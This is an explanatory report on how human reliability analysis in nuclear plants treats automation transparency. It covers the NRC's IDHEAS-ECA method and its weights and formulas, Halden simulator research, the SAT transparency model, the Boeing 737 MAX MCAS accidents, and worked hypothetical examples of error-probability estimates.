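# Automation transparency as a performance-influencing factor in control-room human reliability analysis

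## How human error is estimated in an automated control room

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods for identifying how people can fail at a safety task and estimating how often they will. Nuclear plants rely on it because their safety depends on a few control-room operators as well as on pumps, valves and automatic protections. How likely the operators are to fail depends on conditions such as their training, their procedures and the time they have. Another is automation transparency, the degree to which operators can see what automation is doing, why, and within what limits.

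### The crew and the automation

A conventional reactor usually has three or four people at its controls. *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability for First-of-a-Kind Technologies* (Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye, 2022) describes a typical crew as a senior reactor operator, a turbine operator, a unit supervisor and a shift technical advisor. One control room normally serves one or two reactors, though some Canadian plants run four from a single room. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that every plant must keep a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times. It published the rule in 1983.

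*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) follows the psychologist Raja Parasuraman in defining automation as a machine carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. A nuclear plant has a great deal of automation in its individual equipment. A controller holds the water in a tank at a set level, an interlock keeps a valve shut while opening it would be unsafe, and a protection system shuts down the reactor when a measurement crosses a limit. Most of the time, the crew has no reason to think about these systems.

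It is not entirely clear whether that makes today's plants "highly automated." Blackett and colleagues describe conventional plants as having low levels of automation and relying heavily on manual control. But *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* (Blackett, 2023) reports a workshop where psychologists and plant experts thought modern conventional plants were already highly automated. Both descriptions are partly right, because the protections are fast and automatic, but operators still do much of the work of steering a plant through a disturbance by following a procedure step by step.

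*Human errors and influencing factors in digital control rooms* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2024) reviews what is new in these rooms. Soft controls, which operators work through software on a screen, replace physical switches. Large shared displays give the whole crew an overview, and alarm systems filter and rank alarms before anyone sees them. Computerised procedures come in three grades. The simplest shows the paper procedure on a screen. The middle grade adds live plant data and works out the logic of each step. The most advanced has built-in controls and can carry out a sequence of steps itself, which is full procedure automation.

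Automated control rooms introduce their own kinds of error. An operator can open the right screen but select the wrong pump, think a controller is in automatic mode when it is in manual, or forget to click the confirmation button after doing everything else correctly. If the computerised procedure system fails, the crew has to switch quickly to paper procedures and work through the logic that the computer had been handling.

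Advisory systems, by contrast, recommend or diagnose and leave the action to the operator. Machine-learning advice is at an early stage in the nuclear industry. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes how regulators and companies have been working through a mock case for artificial intelligence in real-time plant monitoring to find out what an application would have to contain.

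The crew still monitors the plant, diagnoses faults, follows procedures, and performs the actions that designers never automated. One such action is feed and bleed, an emergency way of cooling a pressurised water reactor. After a shutdown the core still gives off heat, which the steam generators normally carry away. If the generators lose their water supply, operators can pump cold water straight into the reactor and let the hot coolant escape through relief valves. In some plants, as the NRC explains in its glossary of risk terms, the pumps cannot push water in against full reactor pressure, so operators must first open the relief valves, and must do so in time.

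Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, expect operators of advanced reactors to take few manual actions in routine running and to spend their time monitoring, diagnosing and handling exceptions. One developer, NuScale, has proposed that three senior operators run up to 12 small reactors from one room. Morrow and Hughes Green worry that operators who seldom intervene can lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the plant, what it means and what will happen next. They may then have to regain it at short notice during an abnormal event.

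### Why the risk estimate needs a number for people

Plants and regulators use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the chance of a serious accident. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes it, the method begins with the outcome to prevent, which for a power plant is damage to the fuel in the reactor core. Analysts list the initiating events that could cause it, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each will happen. They draw an event tree to trace how the plant responds, and fault trees to find the combinations of failures that would disable each system. For each sequence that ends in core damage, they multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the probabilities of the failures that must follow it. They add the results for all these sequences to get the core damage frequency.

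Some of the failures in those sequences are human. If cooling the core depends on an operator opening a relief valve, the analyst needs a probability that the operator will fail to open it, just as they need a probability that a pump will fail to start. Without it, the analyst cannot complete the multiplication.

Human actions can contribute substantially to a plant's estimated risk. An old NRC review of plant risk assessments, summarised in *Review of Findings for Human Error Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, found that starting feed and bleed accounted for 1 to 10 per cent of core damage frequency in pressurised water reactors, with an average of 4 per cent. In some instances, a single human action contributed to as much as 40 per cent of core damage frequency. These percentages are model estimates rather than accident counts, and they describe an earlier generation of plants,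 so they are better taken as a sign of how much human actions can matter than as current values.

Human error enters the model as a human failure event, which the NRC defines as a basic event in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because people did nothing or did the wrong thing. Failing to take a required action is an error of omission, while taking a wrong or unneeded action is an error of commission. The term excludes sabotage and slips that the crew corrects in time.

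The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a defined human action fails in a defined scenario. For example, an HEP might apply to opening particular valves in a particular plant, after a given sequence of failures and with a given number of minutes available. There is no HEP for an operator or for opening a valve in general.

Analysts adjust a general human error probability (HEP) to a specific case using performance-influencing factors (PIFs), which some methods call performance-shaping factors. A PIF is a condition, such as training or display quality, that changes the HEP. Analysts multiply the base probability by the PIF's weight, so a weight of 1 has no effect.

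Here is how that works, with made-up numbers. Suppose the base HEP for starting feed and bleed is 0.002, or two failures in a thousand attempts. The analyst then finds that the crew would have to read the key values from a badly arranged display, and the method gives that problem a weight of 5. The new HEP is:

0.002 × 5 = 0.01

In an example accident sequence, the plant loses its normal water supply to the steam generators once in ten years, and the backup supply fails once in 10,000 demands. With the base HEP of 0.002, the frequency of core damage by this route is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.002, or two in 100 million per year. With the poor display, it rises fivefold to one in 10 million per year, although the pumps and valves are the same.

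Choosing the factors and their strength is the hard part. Blackett and colleagues stress that this depends heavily on the judgment of the analyst, who learns about the task by interviewing operators, watching them work and walking through the job with them. For a new type of plant, the analyst can't interview anyone who has run one.

### Five functions and twenty factors

The NRC's current method for analysing events and plant conditions is IDHEAS-ECA, which the agency published in 2022 as the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. An analyst using it first breaks a human action into its critical tasks, the ones that must succeed if the action is to succeed. The next step is to decide which of five cognitive functions each task calls on. With feed and bleed as the example, they are:

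- Detection: noticing cues or gathering information, such as a falling water level in the steam generators.
- Understanding: fitting the information together to make sense of the situation, here that normal cooling is gone.
- Decisionmaking: choosing a strategy or plan, here to start feed and bleed now rather than wait for a pump to come back.
- Action execution: carrying out the plan on the equipment, here by starting the injection pumps and opening the valves.
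- Interteam coordination: working with other teams, for instance the operators out in the plant. Talk inside the control-room crew belongs under the other four.

The human failure event occurs if any one of these functions fails in any critical task. The analyst estimates the probability of each failure, combines these probabilities, and then separately accounts for the chance that the crew does everything right but too late.

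Twenty performance-influencing factors (PIFs) describe the conditions of the surroundings, the plant's systems, the people and the task. Three of them set the base probabilities: how familiar the scenario is, whether the necessary information is available and reliable, and how complex the task is. The other 17 are applied as weights. One of these, which the NRC calls "system and I&C transparency to personnel" (I&C is instrumentation and control), is separate from the quality of the displays.

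IDHEAS-ECA does not list situation awareness as an input, although it overlaps with detection and understanding, and Cheng and colleagues count it among the factors that influence performance with computerised procedures. Researchers commonly measure situation awareness when they test a new control-room design, but an analyst must translate any improvement into inputs that IDHEAS-ECA accepts before it can change an HEP.

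### HAMMLAB and the case for full-scope simulators

Much of the experimental evidence on nuclear operators and automation comes from Halden, a small town in Norway. The Halden Reactor Project began there in 1958 as an international research programme built around a test reactor, and added research on people and technology in 1967. The reactor closed in 2018, but the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which runs the laboratories, points out that the human research did not depend on the reactor. Since 2021 that research has continued as the Halden Human Technology Organisation Project under the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.

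According to Bye (2025), in *IFE Kjernekraft*, 21 parties in 12 countries have signed the current agreement, which has a budget of 170 million Norwegian kroner (about 15 million euros) for 2024 to 2026. Members include the NRC, the US Department of Energy and several Swedish plant operators (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2024). The NRC, which wrote IDHEAS-ECA, therefore helps pay for experiments relevant to that method.

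The project centres on the Halden Man-Machine Laboratory (HAMMLAB), which dates from 1983. IFE's *HAMMLAB* lists three current simulators of a typical pressurised water reactor, a Swedish boiling water reactor and an imagined plant with 12 small reactors, respectively. A crew runs the simulated plant in a control room while researchers introduce faults and watch from a gallery. The researchers record voices, video, every operator action and every alarm, and sometimes eye movements or heart activity. Afterwards they interview the crew, and experts in plant operation rate its performance.

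HAMMLAB's participants are normally licensed operators with experience of real plants, whereas many automation experiments use students on a simplified task. Using such operators makes the experiments expensive and the samples small. Since the mid-1990s the project has run nine full-scope studies of how people work with automation.

A full-scope simulator models the plant's systems in detail and puts the operators in an actual control-room environment. This realism matters because an experiment on whether operators notice a failure is of little use if the failure does not look and sound as it would in a plant. The Halden researchers ran into this problem in 2019, when they tried out a simple teaching simulator with two former operators, each running three small reactors at once. The simulator had 16 alarm tiles and no alarm sound, so the researchers built an extra alarm system and operated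 it by hand from another computer. The simulator also did not model electrical systems, which ruled out many of the more complicated faults. Blackett reports that the team judged the alarm system unusable for further research without extensive redesign.

Analysts also use simulators because real plants provide so little data. Serious events are rare, and their records often leave out the working conditions. The records also tend to leave out how many times other crews did the same task without trouble, which analysts need to turn a count of failures into a probability.

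Simulators do not remove this difficulty altogether. An HEP of 0.002 means one failure in 500 attempts, far more attempts than an experiment with a dozen crews can supply. Such an experiment can compare conditions, for example the same faults with and without a display of what the automation is doing. It is unclear how well the results apply to other kinds of plant, since the Halden automation studies that Blackett and two colleagues describe used simulators of conventional plants. Blackett and colleagues argue that basic human capabilities stay the same from one setting to another. They work at the Halden laboratory and have an interest in that answer, but they also concede that nobody can simply extrapolate the workload of a crew with one reactor to a crew with 12.

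A change to a display can therefore affect an HEP only through a series of steps. The display has to help operators understand what the automation is doing. That understanding has to help them notice sooner, or more often, that the automation has gone wrong, and then take over and bring the plant back under control in the time they have. An improvement at one step may not carry over to the next, since operators can understand a system better and still be no quicker to catch its failures. When HRA analysts claim a lower HEP because of a design feature, they call the reduction credit. Whether a more transparent design justifies any credit is an open question.

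## What operators can be shown about automation

Engineers call automation "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, automation is transparent when operators can see into it. In computer networking, mobile communications and the remote control of robots, a technology is transparent when it works so smoothly that users stop noticing it and feel they are dealing directly with the task. Someone steering an underwater robot, for instance, would attend to the object on the seabed and forget the mechanical arm gripping it.

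Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, call these "seeing-into" and "seeing-through" transparency. Because "transparency" has both meanings, two design teams could agree that a system should be transparent and then build opposite things. Skraaning and colleagues would therefore prefer "apparency" for automation that operators can see into, a word they take from a 1978 report by Sheridan and Verplank on undersea robots. The term has not caught on. Skraaning and colleagues write "seeing-into transparency" through most of their own report, and two years later the NRC still called its factor "transparency."

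### What there is to disclose

Under the seeing-into principle, operators should be able to see the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities, inner workings, performance and effects. Its limits should be listed separately, even though they are arguably part of its capabilities, because operators need to know when the automation will no longer be able to handle the situation.

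A feedwater controller illustrates the list. In a pressurised water reactor, steam generators boil water to drive the turbine, and the controller adjusts a valve to replace the water that boils away. The details and values below are made up.

| What operators can see | What it would be for the feedwater controller |
|---|---|
| Responsibilities | The controller moves the feedwater valve. The crew starts and stops the pumps. |
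| Capabilities | It can hold the water level steady during ordinary changes in power. |
| Limits | It cannot add more water once the valve is fully open, and the crew must take over at very low power. |
| Goals | Keep the level at 50 per cent. |
| Activities | It is closing the valve, which is now 62 per cent open. |
| Inner workings | It compares the reading from level sensor A with the target and moves the valve to reduce the difference. |
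| Performance | The reading has stayed within two points of the target for the past hour. |
| Effects | Less feedwater is flowing into the steam generator. |

Suppose sensor A starts to drift upwards. The controller closes the valve a little, just as it would if there were too much water. The real level falls, but the reading stays close to 50 per cent. An operator who can see only the goal and the performance would think everything was fine. The clues to the fault are that the valve has been closing while the plant's power is steady, less water is entering than is leaving as steam, and the controller depends on a single sensor that disagrees with the one beside it. This is a systemic automation failure, in which the automation may work as designed but the system as a whole fails.

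An operator who sees a problem may still be unable to act on it. Skraaning and colleagues point out that a display may show everything about a piece of automation without giving anyone a way to control it.

### The three levels of the SAT model

The best-known scheme for choosing what to display came from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, developed the SAT model for people who work with "agents," meaning robots or software that plan and act with some independence. They started from the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The SAT model has three corresponding levels of information about the agent:

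- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- Level 2 is why it is doing it: its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 is what the agent expects to happen: the predicted consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

For the feedwater controller, level 1 would show operators that the valve is closing to bring the water level back to 50 per cent. Level 2 would show that sensor A reads 53 per cent. Level 3 might show that the reading should return to its target within two minutes.

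Chen and colleagues take their examples from unmanned vehicles. At level 1, a map can show a proposed route as a dashed line that becomes solid when the operator approves it. At level 2, a display can use larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner and fainter icons for those less suited to the job. The operator can quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest vehicle.

Level 3 is harder to display well because people are poor at judging probabilities. A rise in the probability of success from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest considering ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers.

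A display need not include all three levels. An operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), without the reasoning (level 2).

Pilots have asked for much the same information. When airlines first introduced automated flight controls, the researcher Earl Wiener observed crews and found that they wanted to know what the automation was doing, why, how they had got into this situation, and what it would do next. Barshi, Degani and colleagues, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, report that pilots still ask these questions. Three of them match the SAT levels quite closely. Explaining how the crew got into the situation requires a history, and no SAT level is devoted to that. For a feedwater controller, a graph of the last half hour might be enough.

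Transparency should lower operators' trust when it reveals that the automation is unreliable. Chen and colleagues want operators to accept the automation's decisions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. Overriding matters more to an HRA analyst, because a failure to override is the sort of human failure event that appears in a risk model.

Tests of the SAT model have had mixed results, and almost all of them used military tasks. For a reactor crew, the model is safer to use as a checklist of what a display might include than as a prediction of how well the crew will perform.

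### How deeply operators need to understand

It is also unclear how much operators need to understand about what they see. A feedwater controller follows a rule that an engineer can write down, but some newer software learns from data in ways that even its developers cannot understand. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish three levels of understanding that might be enough in a future plant.

With full comprehension, operators deeply understand how the automation works internally. This level of understanding is realistic for a feedwater controller and for machine-learning models simple enough to interpret directly.

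Attainable comprehension is a more limited level of understanding. The automation itself remains opaque, but operators can work out a simplified rationale for what it does, and so justify its decisions and decide whether to trust them. Skraaning and colleagues call this a translucent box. Methods for explaining machine-learning systems after the fact are mostly designed to provide this level of understanding.

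Skraaning and colleagues found no existing design method for translucent automation, and suggest borrowing from other close working relationships, such as those between a rider and a horse or a hunter and a dog. A rider may know very well what will frighten a horse without being able to explain how its brain works. But the simplified account may leave out whatever matters in a particular emergency. They leave open how much risk a plant would accept by informing operators only on a need-to-know basis.

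In the seeing-through approach, operators have minimal comprehension of the automation and don't notice it at all. Engineers call such automation a black box, but they use that label for two different things. Deep-learning systems are opaque because nobody knows how to follow their workings in detail. Fly-by-wire controls, which carry a pilot's commands to the aircraft electronically, are opaque only to the user. Engineers have chosen to hide their workings because the controls are so robust. Because engineers can model these controls completely, they have a much better chance of predicting how they might fail, though they can still get it wrong.

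### The Boeing 737 MAX

For the 737 MAX, Boeing put larger, more efficient engines on an aircraft first certified in 1967, and had to mount them further forward and higher up. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that this change made the nose more likely to keep rising when it was already high, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

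Boeing's solution was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It used a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it started without a command from them. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

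#### What pilots were not told

In 2012, Boeing considered adding a flight-deck light to indicate an MCAS failure, but dropped the idea on the grounds that a light for the existing speed trim system would cover it. Pilots would at least have learned from the new light that MCAS existed. However, the light might not have lit up in either crash, because it was meant to show that MCAS had failed to activate, and in both crashes MCAS activated when it shouldn't have.

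In a 2014 internal email, a Boeing employee wrote, "With annunciation, failure is minor," and "Without annunciation, failure is major." The same fault counted as less serious if an indicator alerted the crew to it, presumably because pilots who knew about the fault could deal with it. An HRA analyst who claims credit for a transparent display reasons in the same way.

In March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that allowed MCAS to activate at lower speeds. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asking to remove MCAS from the crew's operating manual. The email described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew," meaning that the crew would not notice it. The FAA agreed to the removal. The committee's staff found no evidence showing whether the technical pilot had heard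 about the redesign.

Boeing maintains that it did not hide MCAS and that it repeatedly described the system by name to regulators and airlines. In their report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure accept that Boeing did not conceal MCAS from regulators but conclude that it played the system down. Boeing described MCAS in a 2014 presentation to Southwest Airlines, but pilots' unions at Southwest and American Airlines say their members learned about it only after the first crash.

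Every 737 MAX should also have had an alert to tell the crew when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display, so more than 80 per cent of the fleet had no working alert. Boeing knew this by August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. A year after discovering the fault, it gave Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, a manual that described the alert as working. A pilot who trusted that manual could have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

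#### What the faulty sensors caused

On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty angle-of-attack sensor on its left side. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column started shaking to warn of a stall. Other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes, but not which side was correct. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

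Pilots on a 737 can normally stop an unwanted nose-down movement of the stabiliser by pulling back on the column, which trips a switch that cuts out the electric motor. But MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers had the switch disabled whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would stop a faulty autopilot but not MCAS, and Barshi and colleagues point out that the pilots had no way to tell which system was moving the stabiliser. The aircraft's behaviour looked random to the crew, even though an engineer with the design documents could have predicted it exactly.

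The captain corrected the aircraft with a thumb switch after each of 21 MCAS activations, then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct it enough. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A day earlier, a different crew had landed the same aircraft safely with the same fault. A third pilot, travelling in the spare seat, had worked out what was happening and told them to cut power to the stabiliser motor. That crew's captain left this step out of the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know about it.

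Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, after another faulty sensor triggered MCAS four times in about six minutes. All 157 people on board died, bringing the death toll for the two flights to 346. Skraaning and colleagues give 364, apparently by swapping two digits. A rescue diver also died while searching for bodies from the Lion Air flight.

Skraaning and colleagues think transparency could have helped the pilots tremendously, but Barshi and colleagues give some reasons for caution. The Lion Air crew's confusion began before MCAS did anything, with a stall warning a few feet above the ground and a control column that kept shaking. Such stress narrows attention and makes it harder to reason through a complicated fault. The crew would have had to take in any further message on the display while dealing with everything else.

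The Ethiopian crew had supposedly heard about MCAS and reviewed the procedure for disabling it. If so, knowing about the system was not enough to save them. Such training covers a system's responsibilities and capabilities, but a live indication would also have shown the crew its current activity, which was moving the stabiliser. Pilots would still need time to act on that indication. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic."

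### Hidden automation that works

Electronic stability control in cars is also hidden automation. When a car begins to skid, the system brakes individual wheels and can reduce engine power to keep the car pointing where the driver is steering. Most drivers never think about it. Skraaning and colleagues say it saves thousands of lives worldwide each year, and see little technical reason to show drivers its inner workings.

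The US safety standard *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (NHTSA, 2014) requires cars to have a warning light in clear view of the driver. The light must come on when the stability control system detects a malfunction and stay on until the fault is gone. Carmakers may also make the light flash when the system is working, but they don't have to. A second light is required if the driver can switch the system into a mode that no longer meets the standard's stability tests.

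The two systems also differ in what the person at the controls must do. A driver does not have to supervise stability control or correct its mistakes during a skid, but Boeing relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS. Its chief engineer for commercial aircraft told Congress that the company had assumed crews would counteract an unwanted activation by trimming the aircraft. It is hard to justify hiding automation from people who are expected to correct its failures.

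Skraaning and colleagues speculate that the seeing-through design of MCAS might have been acceptable if the system had required consistent readings from several sensors and better maintenance had made those sensors less likely to fail. A nuclear interlock could meet such conditions. But if the plant's risk model includes an operator action to correct a malfunctioning interlock, the crew needs some way to detect the malfunction.

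### The cost of showing more

Showing operators everything about the automation may not be safest, because display space and operators' attention are limited. The feedwater controller above needed eight entries. If a control room showed the same for 200 controllers, its displays would hold 1,600 entries, nearly all of them irrelevant at any given moment. Skraaning and colleagues expect that a radical seeing-into approach would almost certainly overload operators. They cite a 2009 experiment at HAMMLAB, the Halden simulator laboratory, as evidence that this approach can distract crews from their main tasks.

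Chen and colleagues likewise expect workload to rise with the amount of information on a display. Designers can offset some of the added workload by combining values in one graphic or having the computer calculate projections that operators would otherwise work out in their heads. But extra information does not always help, even when it is easy to read. In one air traffic control study that Chen and colleagues describe, controllers benefited from seeing how uncertain the automation's inputs were, but adding the projected flight paths did not make them significantly more accurate.

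Designers have no accepted rule for deciding how much to show. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues found no guidance on when to choose seeing-into or seeing-through transparency, and little on how to apply either. Researchers on Linköping University's *Explain yourself* project also describe a shortage of guidance and experimental findings. The cases of MCAS and stability control suggest that designers should first ask whether the operator is expected to step in, but the answer doesn't determine how much detail the operator needs or when to show it.

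One possible answer is to vary the amount of information with the situation. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues, in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed 14 empirical papers and found that researchers were moving in this direction, away from displays that always show a great deal. For example, a display might show only a controller's goal and current reading in normal operation, then add its inputs and reasoning when two sensors disagree. But the software must then detect a problem before it shows the details that would help the crew detect it.

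Another option is to let operators choose the level of transparency. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a decision aid for controlling uninhabited vehicles. Greater transparency made people more accurate in deciding when to use the automation's advice, but people who could choose their own level were no more accurate than those with a fixed one.

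## How IDHEAS turns poor transparency into an error probability

IDHEAS-ECA breaks each of its 20 performance-influencing factors (PIFs) down into attributes, which are specific conditions that make errors more likely. To assess a control room's transparency, an analyst goes through a short list of attributes, decides which ones apply to the task, and looks up a number for each, rather than rating transparency on a scale from good to bad. The factors come from the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), the framework from which the agency develops methods for particular uses. IDHEAS-ECA keeps all 20 factors but has fewer attributes, because the agency did not want to overburden analysts.

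### What counts as a transparency problem

The NRC defines "system and I&C transparency to personnel" as how the design logic of systems and their instrumentation and control (I&C) affects human performance. Operators who do not know how a system works, or how it depends on other systems, can misunderstand it in an unusual scenario and make errors. A crew might run an opaque controller for years without trouble, as long as it behaves as they expect.

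Automation transparency in the broader sense also includes seeing what the automation is currently doing, which IDHEAS-ECA mostly covers under two other factors. The human-system interface factor covers the design of displays and controls, such as whether an alarm stands out from a crowded background or whether two displays use the same units. The information availability and reliability factor covers whether the information the crew needs is available, correct, and on time.

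In the example of the feedwater controller with a drifting sensor, the crew has an information problem if the control room has no reading of the valve's position. They have an interface problem if the reading is there but hard to pick out from the ones around it. They have a transparency problem if they can see the valve closing but don't know that the controller relies on a single sensor. In the SAT model, what the automation is doing (level 1) belongs mostly to the interface and information factors, while its reasons and what it will do next (levels 2 and 3) belong mostly to transparency.

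Many engineers would call two of the interface attributes transparency problems. One is an unclear division of work between people and automation. The other is confusion about the state of a control, for example because it resets automatically without a clear indication. These attributes have weights of 9 and 10 for action execution, far more than any weight the transparency factor has for understanding.

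### The weights for transparency

These are all the weights for the transparency factor. A dash means that the attribute does not apply to that function.

| Attribute | Detection | Understanding | Decision-making | Action execution | Interteam coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC0: no impact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| SIC1: special conditions make the system act in ways its designers did not intend | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | – |
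| SIC2: the system does not reset as intended | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 | – |
| SIC3: the system is too complex or opaque for personnel to predict its behaviour | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| SIC4: the system's failure modes are not transparent to personnel | – | 2 | – | – | – |

SIC1 and SIC2 describe systems that misbehave. SIC2 has the largest weight in the table, 10. It applies, for example, when an operator correctly presses the start button for a pump that is still locked out because its protection never reset. Only SIC3 and SIC4 describe systems that are hard to see into, and each doubles the probability of failing to understand the situation. The weights of 1.1 are placeholders for effects that nobody has measured.

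### From a base probability to an HEP

The analyst works out a probability of failure for each cognitive function that a critical task needs, and then combines these probabilities. The calculation starts with the three base factors: scenario familiarity, information availability and reliability, and task complexity. Their attributes have probabilities instead of weights. For understanding, a scenario that crews have trained for but rarely carry out has a probability of 0.01, while an event as rare as the Fukushima accident has 0.3. The base probability is the chance that at least one of the three factors leads to a failure:

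base = 1 − (1 − familiarity) × (1 − information) × (1 − complexity)

If no attribute of any base factor applies, this formula gives zero, which would mean the crew never fails. The NRC therefore sets a minimum error probability of 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for understanding, decisionmaking and interteam coordination. It assumes these are the lowest a crew can achieve when its members check each other's work and someone supervises them.

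The other 17 factors raise the base probability through their weights. Each weight is a ratio, the human error rate when the attribute is present divided by the rate when it is absent. With a single weight, the analyst simply multiplies. With several, they add up the amounts by which the weights exceed 1:

probability for one function = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

Two weights of 2 therefore triple the base probability, whereas multiplying them would quadruple it. The difference is much greater for large weights. If a system fails to reset (10) and the division of work with the automation is unclear (9), the formula raises the probability of an execution error by a factor of 18, while multiplication would raise it by a factor of 90. The NRC concedes that a sum may not always be a good estimate when factors affect each other, and it had already listed the combined effect of several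 factors among the areas of IDHEAS-G that need more research.

R stands for recovery, the chance that the crew notices and corrects an error in time. It is normally 1, which means no credit for recovery, and an R of 2 would halve the probability. To claim more than 1, the analyst has to show that:

- the crew can still go back and do the failed task correctly;
- cues will tell them that something is wrong;
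- at least one crew member is responsible for watching for those cues;
- the cues will come early enough to leave time for the correction.

The NRC gives no standard values for R, and it warns that the base probabilities and weights already include the benefit of ordinary checking. An analyst who claims recovery because operators check each other's work would count that benefit twice.

The next step is to combine the functions. The cognitive part of the error probability, Pc, is the chance that at least one function fails in at least one critical task:

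Pc = 1 − (1 − first function) × (1 − second function) × …

Pc assumes that the crew has enough time, and Pt covers the cases where it does not. Both the time that the action requires and the time available for it are uncertain, so the analyst estimates a probability distribution for each. Pt is the chance that the time required is longer than the time available:

Pt = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the probability density of the time available, and F(t) is the probability that the crew needs no more than time t. In one of the NRC's illustrations, the median time required is 20 minutes and the median time available is 30 minutes. Pt is 0.0029 if both times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. It rises to 0.025 if the time available follows a Weibull distribution instead, and drops to 0.00013 if the analyst treats the time available as exactly 30 minutes.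 The choice of distribution can therefore matter more than any weight for opacity.

The feeling of being rushed is its own PIF, time pressure and stress, and goes into Pc rather than Pt. Opaque automation could also affect Pt, since a crew that takes over late has less time left to act.

Finally, the analyst combines the two parts:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

If Pc is 0.02 and Pt is 0.01, the HEP is 0.0298. This is slightly less than their sum because the two kinds of failure can coincide.

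### A controller that hides a leak

In this hypothetical case, an automatic controller keeps the water in a tank at a set level by adjusting a make-up valve. A pipe below the tank begins to leak slowly. The controller opens the valve a little further, which holds the level, so the low-level alarm never sounds. The controller is working as designed, but the crew has to find and isolate the leak before the make-up water runs out.

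The analyst treats the whole action as one critical task that needs four functions: detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. Operators read the make-up flow on a secondary screen once an hour, so the analyst assumes they will notice that it has gone up. Working out why is harder, because the cause might be a leak, a faulty flow meter or a change elsewhere in the plant. The task complexity factor has an attribute for situations with several possible explanations, which gives understanding a base error probability of 0.01. The other three functions stay at their minimum values.

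Suppose the operators cannot predict how the controller will behave, because they don't know that it will quietly make up for a loss of water. The analyst selects SIC3:

0.01 × [1 + (2 − 1)] = 0.02

The operators may also not know that a leak can coexist with a normal level reading. The analyst could add SIC4 for this hidden failure mode:

0.01 × [1 + (2 − 1) + (2 − 1)] = 0.03

A second analyst looks at the same control room and decides that the steady level is masking the leak. Masked key information is an attribute of the information factor, with a base probability of 0.2 for understanding. Since it belongs to a base factor, it goes into the first formula:

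1 − (1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.208

The second analyst's probability is about 0.21, roughly seven times the first analyst's higher figure. The rest of the calculation leaves this gap almost unchanged. With an assumed Pt of 0.001, the HEP is 0.012 without any transparency problem, 0.022 with SIC3, 0.032 with SIC3 and SIC4, and 0.21 with masked information.

Other descriptions of the leak are possible too. Each row below starts from the same base of 0.01 and adds only the attributes named.

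| How the analyst describes the problem | Factor | Probability of failing to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Operators cannot predict the controller's behaviour | Transparency | 0.02 |
| They also don't know how it can fail | Transparency | 0.03 |
| A small part of the key information is missing | Information | 0.06 |
| Poor training on failure modes makes operators stop gathering data too soon | Training | 0.15 |
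| Key information is masked | Information | 0.21 |
| No guidance tells operators to confirm data that may mislead them | Procedures | 0.30 |

These descriptions differ slightly in meaning, and an analyst would need evidence for any of them, but several could apply to the same crew at once. If an operator doesn't know how the controller can fail, the cause might be an opaque design or a lack of training, and the weight is 2 in one case and 15 in the other.

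### Choosing between opaque and masked

The definitions help to some extent. The information factor is about whether the crew can perceive what they need, while transparency is about whether they understand the system that produced it. If the control room displayed only the tank level, the operators would have no direct sign of the leak, and the second analyst would have a good case for masked information. If a trend of the make-up flow were displayed beside the level, it would be hard to call anything masked, and SIC3 would fit better. A secondary screen that operators read once an hour falls between these cases.

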